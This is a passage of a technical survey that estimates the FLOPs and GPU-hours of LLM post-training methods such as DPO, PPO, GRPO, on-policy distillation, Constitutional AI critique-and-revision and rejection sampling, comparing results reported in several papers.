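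The cost is easy to write down. Suppose the policy writes k responses of L tokens to each prompt, a scorer with R parameters reads them all, and the policy trains on the best and the worst. The FLOPs per prompt are

L × (2kN + 2kR + 16N).

With four responses per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the scorer, the 60,000 prompts in the worked example take 7.7 EFLOP, twice the loop cost of ordinary DPO. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, they take 22.6 EFLOP, which equals the full cost of ordinary DPO because the same models process the same number of tokens. Writing and grading the responses counts as loop cost instead of data cost.

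A paper that reports only loop cost would therefore show online DPO taking almost six times as much compute as ordinary DPO, even though the full costs of a single run are equal. The full costs differ from the second run onward because runs of ordinary DPO can share one dataset. Ten runs of ordinary DPO take 57 EFLOP in total, while ten runs of online DPO with the same judge take 226 EFLOP.

Iterative DPO falls in between, since each round needs new data but can train on it more than once. Sarr's calculation covers one example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a 70-billion-parameter model judged its own responses. The model produced 3,964 preference pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next. Sarr estimates that writing prompts, writing responses and judging them took 49,077 calls to the model, or 28 EFLOP if every call used 4,096 tokens. The DPO estimate of 18 EFLOP covers only the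 first round's pairs, and adding the second round's would raise it to 50 EFLOP. Training takes more compute than making the data here, mainly because the judge is no larger than the policy.

A compromise that takes less compute is to have the policy write one batch of responses before training and mix the resulting pairs with existing data. Tülu 3 did this for 19,444 of the pairs in its smaller dataset, and its developers found that including the policy's own responses improved the results. These pairs are less reusable than the rest, because they count as a policy's own responses only for the policy that wrote them.

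### Head-to-head experiments

Two papers from 2024 shaped this debate. Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was superior to PPO, and later work cites them as finding that PPO performed better. Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss function. The Tülu 3 developers cite Ivison and colleagues' finding that a reward model that scores better on reward-model benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, which makes it hard to know how much compute to devote to a reward model.

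Later in the project, the Tülu 3 developers ran their own comparison of PPO and DPO. They trained a reward model on one of the preference datasets they had already made, and used the same prompts for both methods. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per machine, that is about 448 GPU-hours for PPO and 32 for DPO. PPO's average score was similar to DPO's but slightly lower. The developers tried several PPO settings but trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they say that more tuning or compute might well have improved PPO.

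These running times don't include making the preference data. The DPO run took 40% as long as the final one, so suppose that grading its data also cost 40% as much, or $4,000. With compute at $3 per GPU-hour, the total would be about $4,100 for DPO and $5,300 for PPO. PPO would then cost about 1.3 times as much as DPO, though it uses 14 times as many GPU-hours.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in one software framework, using Qwen 2.5 models and the grade-school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark. DPO's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, with three random seeds each. Plain supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.4% and took less GPU time than either.

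GRPO's extra compute improved scores only on problems like those in training. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods including these three scored within 0.54 points of one another. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored slightly below DPO even on GSM8K. Li couldn't run GRPO on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear whether its lead would hold at those sizes. The ranking of the other methods changed with model size. SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion.

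Two more papers give GPU-hours for a reinforcement learning method and for DPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measures the time each method takes to reach a 65% win rate on dialogue data. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses REINFORCE++ as its reinforcement learning method and has a table that separates generation, scoring and training.

| Comparison | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | DPO (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
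|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8 billion parameters | 448 | 32 | 14 |
| Li, 0.5 billion | 6.1 | 0.07 | about 90 |
| Li, 1.5 billion | 2.8 | 0.33 | 8.5 |
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| *TUR-DPO* | 67 | 48 | 1.4 |

DPO used less compute than reinforcement learning in every comparison, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 90. Some of this range is due to the setup. Li reports the largest gap as 46-fold, but that figure compares running times. GRPO used two GPUs and DPO used one, so the gap in GPU-hours is about 90-fold. The GRPO run on the smaller model also took more than twice as long as the one on the larger model, so something other than model size must have slowed it down.

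*TUR-DPO* has the smallest ratio and is the only one of the four papers to compare the methods at equal quality, which is the fairer test. Its numbers need some caution because the carbon emissions it reports for DPO and PPO are twice what its GPU-hours imply, while those for its own method match. Both sets of figures give the same ratio of 1.4 between PPO and DPO.

The DPO figures in the table exclude the compute for writing and grading preference pairs. This omission probably makes little difference for Li's experiment, because a program can check the answers. For DPO to use as much compute as GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, generating the pairs would have to take about 2.5 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the entire GRPO run.

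*Less Data, Better Alignment* introduces DMAPO, a preference method that selects its data by agreement among several evaluators. Training DMAPO took 0.6 GPU-hours, less than a third of DPO's 2.0. Generating and scoring its data took another 13.2, bringing the total to 13.8, the highest of the eight methods in the paper's table. DPO's row has no entries for generation or scoring, and the paper calls DPO and most of the other methods "training-only baselines". The totals therefore compare DMAPO with data preparation included to DPO with its data already available.

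The most informative recent study of quality, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025), compares ordinary (offline) DPO, semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, each used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In semi-online DPO, the model that writes the responses receives the policy's latest parameters only after every few updates. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses to ordinary user requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares responses with those of a baseline model.

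| Method | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Most of the improvement over offline DPO comes from training on fresh responses. Using DPO or GRPO for the update matters much less, and the online methods' results on mathematics are within the margin of error of each other. The AlpacaEval gains are less certain because the reward model favored longer responses, which led the policy to produce longer responses to user requests as training went on. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval's score also corrects for it.

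They don't report total compute, but counting passes gives a rough estimate. Suppose every method uses eight responses per prompt, and the policy and the reward model are the same size. GRPO trains on all eight responses and takes 96N FLOPs per prompt for each token of response length, including the reference model. Online DPO generates and scores eight responses but trains on only two, for a total of 48N. Offline DPO takes 16N in the training loop, plus 32N for generating and scoring responses if it uses each set once. On these assumptions, online DPO matched GRPO with half the compute and beat offline DPO with the same total compute.

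Offline DPO could still use less compute than online DPO by reusing responses. The experiment on user requests had only 1,000 prompts and ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so each prompt came up 48 times. Online DPO needs new responses every time, whereas offline DPO could generate one set and reuse it. Its total compute would then be close to 16N, a third of online DPO's, but its win rate was 23 points lower.

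Semi-online DPO takes as many FLOPs as online DPO, but it should need less time. The generating model receives new parameters every 100 updates, and each update uses 64 prompts, so it can work through 6,400 prompts in large batches without waiting for the trainer. On mathematics this setting scored 58.9%, as good as fully online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in these experiments but give no running times, so the time saved is unknown.

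## Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning

When Liu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by FLOPs in November 2026, GRPO usually came out ahead. Distillation had its clearest advantage when it merged several specialist models into one. People often say that on-policy distillation matches reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute or less, but that claim goes back to two sources from 2025, and neither counts the compute that trained the teacher.

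### What the early figures include

The best-known comparison is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Alibaba. Starting from the same checkpoint with 8 billion parameters, the developers trained one model with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, both on mathematics and programming prompts. The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

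| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning and used 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many. But the developers had already fine-tuned the starting checkpoint on text from larger Qwen3 models, and they don't give the GPU-hours for that step. The teacher was a larger model with either 32 billion parameters or 235 billion (22 billion active). The report doesn't break down the 1,800 GPU-hours, so it's unclear whether they include running the teacher.

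Neither figure includes training the teacher. That makes sense for Alibaba, which wanted the large models as products anyway. A team that had to train a teacher for this one student would save compute only if the teacher took less than 16,120 GPU-hours, the difference between the two runs. It would probably take more. Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model uses four times as many FLOPs per token as on an 8-billion-parameter one, so the same number of tokens would take roughly 72,000 GPU-hours. The team would need to distill at least five such students to save that much compute, and Alibaba distilled six smaller models.

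Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result in October 2025. Its student, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written responses. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The company says the alternative would take 9 to 30 times as much compute.

The alternative in that calculation is more fine-tuning on teacher-written text, not reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines didn't run this extra fine-tuning either, but extrapolated from earlier results that the student would reach 70% after about 2 million prompts. It gives no FLOPs for reinforcement learning, and assumes that Alibaba's 17,920 GPU-hours amount to about as much compute as the extrapolated fine-tuning.

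| Step | Teacher (EFLOP) | Student (EFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts, the shared start | 850 | 380 |
| Fine-tuning on 2 million prompts, extrapolated | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| On-policy distillation | 84 | 82 |

On-policy distillation takes 166 EFLOP, including the teacher's passes. The alternative takes 1,500 EFLOP (9 times as much) if the fine-tuning dataset already exists, and 4,900 EFLOP (30 times as much) if the teacher has to write it. Counting the teacher's compute makes distillation look better here, because the alternative uses the same teacher far more heavily.

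Both ratios leave out the compute for the starting point that the two methods share. The second row is about four times the first, so it presumably covers only the additional 1.6 million prompts. A team starting from the base model would also need the compute in the first row, whichever method it used. Adding that to both sides reduces the ratios from 9 and 30 to 3.4 and 4.4, though the saving in FLOPs stays the same.

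The table overstates the compute used for distillation because its figure assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters. Thinking Machines actually used one with 8 billion because it performed slightly better. With the smaller teacher's FLOPs, the ratio of 9 becomes about 15.

Thinking Machines also estimates a saving of about 18 times in GPU-hours, since the teacher's scoring runs efficiently in parallel. Dividing 1,500 by the student's 82 EFLOP gives the same number, so the estimate in effect treats the teacher as free. It also takes no account of how slowly models generate text. Zhang and colleagues measured both FLOPs and time for an 8-billion-parameter student that started from the base model:

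| Method | EFLOP | Hours on eight GPUs | AIME 2024 (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 180 | 148 | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher-written text | 220 | 57 | 41.7 | 55.4 |

On-policy distillation kept far more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Pro, which neither method trained on. It used fewer FLOPs, but the advantage was only 1.2-fold and it took 2.6 times as long. Thinking Machines started from a student that had already learned most of what fine-tuning could teach it with little compute, which probably explains much of the difference in FLOP savings.

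In a separate comparison, this time with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines estimated that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the base model it had started from. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The rest of the estimated saving comes from shorter responses and smaller batches. The estimate excludes the compute used for the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

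### GRPO against outside teachers

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with both methods and plotted accuracy against cumulative FLOPs. The teachers were finished Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them in "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same prompts, learning rate and batch size, with eight rollouts per prompt. The mathematics score is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a third set of competition problems.

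| Student and task | GRPO | Distillation from an outside teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics, best learning rate for each method | 18.9% at 7.8 EFLOP | 4B teacher: 18.4% at 14.3 EFLOP |
| 8B, mathematics | 40.1% at 27.9 EFLOP | 8B and 32B teachers: 37–38% at 65–100 EFLOP |
| 4B, programming | 46.4% at 0.6 EFLOP | 8B teacher: 36.7% at 45.7 EFLOP; 32B teacher: 28.7% at 68.7 EFLOP |

GRPO's advantage was largest in programming, where distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher used more than 100 times as much compute and peaked almost 18 points lower. For the smallest student on mathematics, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy and differed mainly in compute.

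A larger teacher didn't help. In the standard mathematics runs with the smallest student, distillation used 1.4 to 4.7 times as much compute as GRPO, depending on the teacher. The formula 1 + T/(5S) gives 1.5 for the smallest teacher and 4.8 for the largest, so the teacher's passes account for nearly all the extra compute.

Liu and colleagues sorted the training problems into eight categories, according to how often the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved them in 32 attempts. GRPO did better than distillation on held-out problems of the same kind in all eight categories, including the one that the student had never solved and the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. Distillation should have had its best chance of beating GRPO on problems that the student can't solve, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

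A likely reason is that problems never solved in 32 attempts were not necessarily impossible. Each group had 442 training problems, and the run used 12,800 prompts with eight rollouts each, so GRPO made about 230 attempts at each problem. A few lucky successes would have given it something to learn from.

Results on the competition problems were more mixed. Distillation did better than GRPO after training on three of the eight groups, and the teacher itself did badly on all three. The distilled students scored between 15% and 18% whichever group they trained on, while GRPO's scores ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. The students seem to have learned general reasoning habits from the teacher that had little to do with the particular problems.

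The same effect was stronger in models trained only on programming. Students of the 32-billion-parameter teacher scored 33–34% on the mathematics test, about the same as a GRPO model trained on mathematics, while GRPO models trained on programming scored only 21–25%. A comparison that tests only the skill in the training data therefore misses part of the benefit of the teacher's compute.

### Why the results differ from Qwen3's

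Liu and colleagues varied nine aspects of the setup, including the learning rate, batch size, distillation loss and training software, and GRPO stayed ahead at matched settings. One variation is especially relevant because, like the Qwen3 and Thinking Machines runs, it started from a fine-tuned student. This 4-billion-parameter student had already learned from teacher-written text and started at 51.0% on the mathematics test. GRPO raised its score to 57.7% within about 40 EFLOP. Distillation from two 32-billion-parameter teachers lowered the score to about 36%, and it was still at least 8 points below its starting value after 120 EFLOP.

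The Salesforce team also tried Thinking Machines' software, with a newer student and teacher of 9 billion parameters each. After 40 steps, GRPO scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 and the distilled student scored 1.3%. But this run used 64 prompts per step, whereas Thinking Machines had used about 510 for its reasoning experiment. The company warns in its post that this kind of distillation needs a much larger batch when the teacher isn't close to the student. Smaller batches worked better in the Salesforce team's test, but the team tried batches of at most 256 prompts and kept the total number of prompts fixed.

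The amount of training differs even more. If Alibaba's reinforcement learning took about 1,500 EFLOP, as Thinking Machines assumes, it used nearly 150 times as much compute as Salesforce's 10.1 EFLOP run. GRPO may be the better use of the first few tens of EFLOP, while distillation from a strong teacher may still improve the model after the gains from reinforcement learning slow. Neither set of experiments tests this directly. The Salesforce results are therefore good evidence against a general tenfold saving, but they don't show that Alibaba's figures are wrong.

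### One rollout or eight

Distillation from outside teachers did beat GRPO when Liu and colleagues cut its rollouts per prompt from eight to one and trained for eight times as many steps. The total number of rollouts stayed the same, but the student saw eight times as many prompts. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher then reached 47.7%, compared with 38.8% for GRPO at its best. The 8-billion-parameter student reached 50.6%, also above GRPO.

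The advantage was limited to training on mathematics alone. On programming, the students stopped at 32–36%, more than 10 points below GRPO. When the training data combined mathematics and programming, the lead on mathematics disappeared. With four subjects, training became unstable, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 18.9% to 7.2%, rose to 37.7% and ended at 0.3%. Even on mathematics alone, the run took longer than the version with eight rollouts because it had many more steps.

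GRPO can't learn from a single rollout per prompt, because the group's average is then that rollout's own reward and the advantage is always zero. Distillation can, which is a real strength that a fair comparison should allow. But published savings are hard to interpret when the two methods use different group sizes. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation took less time than GRPO because it used fewer rollouts per prompt. The paper's own method uses a teacher but generates groups as GRPO does, and its running times were within 12.5% of GRPO's.

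The 50-fold saving at Salesforce can be split in the same way. The student matched its GRPO-trained teacher using 1.62 EFLOP with eight rollouts per prompt and 0.2 EFLOP with one, compared with 10.1 EFLOP for GRPO. The saving is therefore about 6-fold at equal group sizes, and using one rollout instead of eight adds a further factor of about 8. The teacher's detailed feedback accounts for only part of the 50-fold saving.

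### Growing responses and mismatched teachers

Students distilled from separate teacher models began writing responses of the maximum length early in training. Liu and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter thinking model into a base model of the same size. By the ninth step the average response had passed 7,000 tokens, and from the nineteenth step on nearly every response hit the limit of 7,168. When trained with GRPO, the same student wrote responses of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for about the first 55 steps and ended at 3,813.

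The teacher's long responses don't fully explain the length of the student's. On test problems with a higher limit, the thinking models averaged 12,000 to 13,000 tokens, while their students averaged about 28,000 to 30,000. Much of the extra text was useless. In a sample of 500 student responses, 64% contained a repeating loop and 49% lacked an answer in the required format. Only 17% of the GRPO model's responses contained a loop. A student of the 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained on both mathematics and programming, also put Chinese characters in every sampled response, though the prompts were in English.

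Besides taking more compute, responses that reach the limit before giving an answer score zero.

Differences between teacher and student seem to be the underlying problem. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested two teachers with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a copy of the student after reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher in mathematics, but the student didn't improve. The most probable tokens of student and teacher increasingly overlapped during successful runs, while the overlap barely changed in failed ones.

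Long responses make the mismatch worse. Li and colleagues cut off students' responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuation was 37 points more accurate than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points more accurate. The teacher's feedback on late tokens is therefore much less useful, although each of those tokens takes at least as much compute to score. Students learned best when responses were limited to about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and training with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 eventually became unstable.

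Stopping rollouts early helps with both problems. Zhang and colleagues began with very short rollouts and raised the limit by 256 tokens at each step. Their 8-billion-parameter student scored 44.0% on AIME 2024, nearly the same as with full rollouts, using 75 EFLOP instead of 180. Keeping the limit at 256 tokens throughout took only 3.4 EFLOP, but accuracy fell to 30.8%. Rollouts that short ruined a 1.7-billion-parameter student's performance on general knowledge. Liu and colleagues didn't test early stopping, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with GRPO, so its effect on the ranking is unknown.

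Another remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses before distillation. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 responses for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which made the later distillation much more successful. The total should include the compute for both steps. If the responses averaged 4,000 tokens, writing them took 6.4 EFLOP and fine-tuning on them once took 8.2 EFLOP. Together, the two steps used about as much compute as the whole GRPO run on the Salesforce student of that size.

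### A model's own GRPO checkpoint as the teacher

The only teacher that worked reliably at Salesforce was the student's own GRPO checkpoint. This checkpoint is close to the student because GRPO changed the 4-billion-parameter base model's weights by less than a hundredth as much as Alibaba's full training did. Distilling from it also avoided the growth in response length, which ended at 3,741 tokens on average.

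| Student and task | Accuracy after GRPO | GRPO (EFLOP) | Distillation to match it (EFLOP) | Both (EFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 33.9% | 10.1 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 40.1% | 27.9 | About 1 | About 29 |
| Qwen3 4B, programming | 46.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 40.0% | 14.4 | 0.36 | 14.8 |

The mathematics rows use one rollout per prompt. The saving in the fourth column ranges from about 2-fold on programming to 50-fold on mathematics. (For Olmo, Liu and colleagues report a 56-fold saving, but the saving calculated from their FLOPs is 40-fold.) Distilling a single specialist adds to the total compute, however large the saving.

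Using more compute for the teacher didn't help either. GRPO-trained teachers with 8 and 14 billion parameters were more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter one, but their 4-billion-parameter students ended up slightly worse. Running GRPO on a thinking model before using it as a teacher gave even less stable results. One student of such a teacher reached 38.7% and then fell to 26.0%, and another fell to 6.6%, below its starting score.

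The extra compute did benefit the Olmo student, which kept improving after it matched its teacher and reached 51% after 1.25 EFLOP of distillation. The two stages together used about 9% more compute than GRPO alone and gained 11 points. Liu and colleagues don't know why. The Qwen students also overtook their teachers, but only by a point or two, so a team shouldn't count on a gain of this size.

### Merging several specialists

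Distillation is more useful when a model has to do several things. A GRPO checkpoint trained on mathematics is no substitute for one trained on programming, and a team that wants one model for both has two options. It can run GRPO on a mixture of the two, or it can train two specialists and distil them into a fresh copy of the base model. The second option takes less compute if

specialist 1 + specialist 2 + distillation < joint GRPO.

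This holds if the joint run is sufficiently less efficient than the separate ones.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter base model. Training the mathematics and programming specialists took 10.7 EFLOP in total, nearly all of it for mathematics, and distilling both into one student took another 0.55 EFLOP. This matched the accuracy of joint GRPO with 42% less compute, which implies that the joint run took about 19 EFLOP.

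| | Two subjects | Four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Training the specialists (EFLOP) | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Distillation (EFLOP) | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Total (EFLOP) | 11.25 | 15.55 |
| Distillation as a share of specialist training | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| FLOPs saved compared with joint GRPO | 42.0% | 31.6% |

The four-subject version added general knowledge and instruction-following. In both versions, the merged student had a higher average accuracy than joint GRPO reached at any point in the runs. Joint GRPO did better than the specialists on instruction-following but worse on mathematics and programming.

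Adding teachers doesn't increase the compute for each distillation step, because the software sends each rollout only to the specialist for its subject, so each token needs just one teacher pass. The number of specialists does affect the compute needed to build them, which is over 90% of the total here. Omitting that compute would reduce the total from 11.25 EFLOP to 0.55 and make distillation appear to use about 1/35 as much compute as joint GRPO.

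Joint training is less efficient partly because subjects interfere with each other. The programming specialist's responses averaged about 1,000 tokens and the mathematics specialist's about 7,700. When GRPO was used to train one model on both subjects, its programming responses became 3.6 times as long as the specialist's, so each one took more compute. Training settings also differed, with the programming specialist using half the batch size and less than half the steps. But a second joint run that kept each subject's own settings still did worse than the merged student, so the settings don't fully explain the result.

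The pipeline also lets different groups train specialists at the same time on different software, and a team can replace one specialist without retraining the others. With the figures above, retraining the programming specialist and merging again would take 1.15 EFLOP, compared with about 19 EFLOP for another joint run. Developers of several large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, already merge specialists this way.

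An outside teacher could not replace the specialists. The 8-billion-parameter thinking model was the most accurate model in the experiment, and using it as the teacher would have avoided the 10.7 EFLOP of specialist training. But its student averaged at most 26.7% on two subjects and fell to nearly zero on most of the four.

### Limits and contrary results

Liu and colleagues tested only the standard form of on-policy distillation. They acknowledge that newer variants might narrow the gap, including those that combine the teacher's feedback with rewards for correct answers, weight tokens differently or generate rollouts while the student trains. They say that nobody can yet predict, without trying it, whether a model will be a stable teacher. Overlap in likely tokens correlated with success, but they measured this for only one student.

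*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a result that favours one of these variants, a modified form of distillation that raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. On logic puzzles, another of the paper's tasks, standard distillation collapsed partway through training, much as it had at Salesforce.

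The paper counts updates, which leaves out the teacher's compute. The teacher had 8 billion parameters, so with equal batches and response lengths, each distillation update would take 1.9 times as much compute as a GRPO update. The 150 distillation updates would then equal about 290 GRPO updates, and the new method would probably still be ahead. But the teacher had also been trained with 105 GRPO updates, which at its size would equal about 490 on the student. The total compute would then equal nearly 800 GRPO updates on the student, more than three times as many as the paper reports. The method looks promising for a team that already has such a teacher, but the published results don't show which method is better for a team without one.

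All of the Salesforce training tasks had answers that a program could check, which suits GRPO. Much of alignment concerns qualities such as tone or helpfulness, for which GRPO would need a reward model or judge, while distillation needs only a teacher. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter assistant on company documents, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the assistant's earlier version as the teacher, raised the score to 83%, and the assistant kept what it had learned from the documents. Thinking Machines does not report the FLOPs for this run, but the teacher needed no extra training because it was the model the team had started with.

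## Counting critiques, edits and discarded data

Much of the text that models generate for an alignment run never becomes training data for the policy, because a revision replaces it or a filter removes it. The finished dataset doesn't show how much text was discarded, so a compute estimate based on the dataset's size omits the compute used to generate that text. The omitted compute can exceed the compute used for training.

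### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each prompt, a helpful assistant model wrote a draft, then critiqued and revised it four times, producing nine pieces of text. The lengths in the table are invented.

| Pass | Times per prompt | Tokens each | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
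| Draft | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Critique | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Revision | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| **Total** | 9 | | **1,400** |

The number of generated tokens per training example depends on which revisions the team keeps. The paper's introduction and Lambert's textbook both describe fine-tuning on the final revisions, which would mean 1,400 generated tokens for each 200-token example. According to the paper's method section, however, the team fine-tuned on the revisions from all four steps, which gives four examples per prompt and 350 generated tokens per example.

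If the model that writes the text and the policy each have N parameters, generating the 1,400 tokens takes 2,800N FLOPs. One pass of fine-tuning takes 4,800N FLOPs on all four revisions, or 1,200N on the last one alone. Generating the data therefore takes 58% as much compute as fine-tuning in the first case and 233% as much in the second, even though the generated text is the same.

A model can use more compute reading its input than writing its output. Bai and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to its input. If these examples came to 2,000 tokens, the eight critique and revision calls would read 16,000 tokens of examples per prompt, 11 times as many tokens as the model writes. Software that caches this shared opening processes the examples only once, so the ledger should record whether caching was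 used.

Some of these passes may be unnecessary. When Bai and colleagues had the model revise its drafts without writing critiques first, the revisions were less harmless for small models but about the same for large ones. Leaving out the critiques would save 400 of the 1,400 tokens, but Bai and colleagues kept them because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions further raised a reward model's harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score.

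The total should also include the compute used to train the assistant that wrote the drafts, if a team has to train one, since that assistant was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It should also include the compute used to generate prompts. Models wrote most of them, including 140,335 of the 182,831 above and another 965,442 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Editing preference pairs and pretraining text

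An editor usually makes one pass over text that already exists. Suppose the team in the earlier DPO example has a 70-billion-parameter editor improve the better response in each of its 60,000 pairs. The editor reads two 500-token responses and writes a new one, which takes 12.6 EFLOP over the dataset, compared with 3.8 EFLOP for the DPO run. Rewriting both responses would take 16.8 EFLOP, as much as the judge used for grading.

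The editor could instead write out only the words it changes. At 50 tokens per pair, this would reduce the editing compute from 12.6 to 8.8 EFLOP. The saving is only 30% because the editor still has to read both responses. If writing takes four times as long per FLOP as reading, it would save about 60% of the GPU time.

For pretraining text, the editor reads each document and writes a new version of roughly the same length. With P for the editor's active parameters, this takes 4P FLOPs per token of text, compared with 6N for training on it once. The editing therefore adds

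4P / 6N = 2P / 3N

to the compute for training. An editor as large as the policy adds two thirds. For a policy of 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, training takes 42,000 EFLOP and the editing 28,000, so a paper that treats the editing as free data preparation leaves out 40% of the total. A 1-billion-parameter editor would add only 4,000 EFLOP.

If the editor has to read every document to find the tenth that need rewriting, it uses 2.2P per token, more than half of what rewriting all of them would take. A small classifier could find those documents with far less compute.

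### Reward models that write out their reasoning

An ordinary reward model with R parameters takes 2R FLOPs per response token. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. If the response has L tokens and the reasoning has w, the compute per response token becomes

2R × (1 + w/L).

In GRPO with 500-token responses and a policy and reward model of 8 billion parameters each, training takes 96 billion FLOPs per response token if the reward model only returns a number. If the reward model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for every response, this rises by a third, to 128 billion. GPU time would rise by about 90%, assuming again that writing takes four times as long per FLOP as the other steps. For an 8,000-token response, the same 1,000 tokens would add only 2% to the FLOPs. Reasoning reward models therefore add proportionally more compute for short chat responses,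 which are also the ones a program usually can't check.

Bai and colleagues compared both kinds of scoring, using a judge that chose the less harmful of two responses. In the simpler version, the judge read the pair and the software compared the probabilities of the answers "(A)" and "(B)", so the judge wrote nothing. In the other, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. On 438 test comparisons, reasoning made large models considerably more accurate. Averaging five samples of reasoning helped a little more but required five times as much generated text.

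The benefit was less clear in the finished policies. The policy trained with reasoned labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained with simple labels. Reasoning also made the judge overconfident, with nearly every probability close to 0% or 100%. The team had to limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the policy from learning extreme responses.

They trained a reward model on the judge's labels so that the judge didn't have to reason during the training loop. The judge labelled 182,831 pairs, while 673,973 prompts of this kind were available for reinforcement learning. Using each prompt once with the judge in the loop would have required at least 3.7 times as many rounds of reasoning. Longer runs save more reasoning, but the reward model then has to score responses from a policy that has changed since the judge labelled the pairs.

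### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model answers the same question repeatedly until a check accepts one of the answers. Only that answer goes into the dataset, but every attempt uses compute. With R now standing for the number of attempts and D for the tokens in each, a model with N parameters uses

2 × R × N × D

FLOPs per accepted answer. Training on the answer once takes 6ND, so finding it takes R/3 times as much compute as training on it. The two are equal at three attempts. (EU regulators have their own rule on discarded samples.)

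Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) count this compute in *Reuse your FLOPs*, where it is large. They selected 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then sampled until they had one correct solution to each. If each problem took 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens, the sampling would use 160 EFLOP in total, while training once on the accepted solutions would use about 0.5 EFLOP.

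Their method, PrefixRL, gives the policy the first 40–80% of a solution and uses reinforcement learning to teach it to finish, without training on these solutions directly. The policy also practises on the original problems without prefixes. With the rejection sampling included, PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the compute of the best alternative, which fine-tuned on the solutions before starting reinforcement learning. A team that already has correct solutions from earlier runs would save even more compute.

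The formula should use the average length of all attempts. Setlur and colleagues note that correct solutions tend to be shorter, so multiplying the length of the accepted answer by R would understate the total. Questions that never produce an acceptable answer also use compute. The safest calculation divides all generated tokens, including those from abandoned questions, by the number of accepted answers.

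### Oversampling

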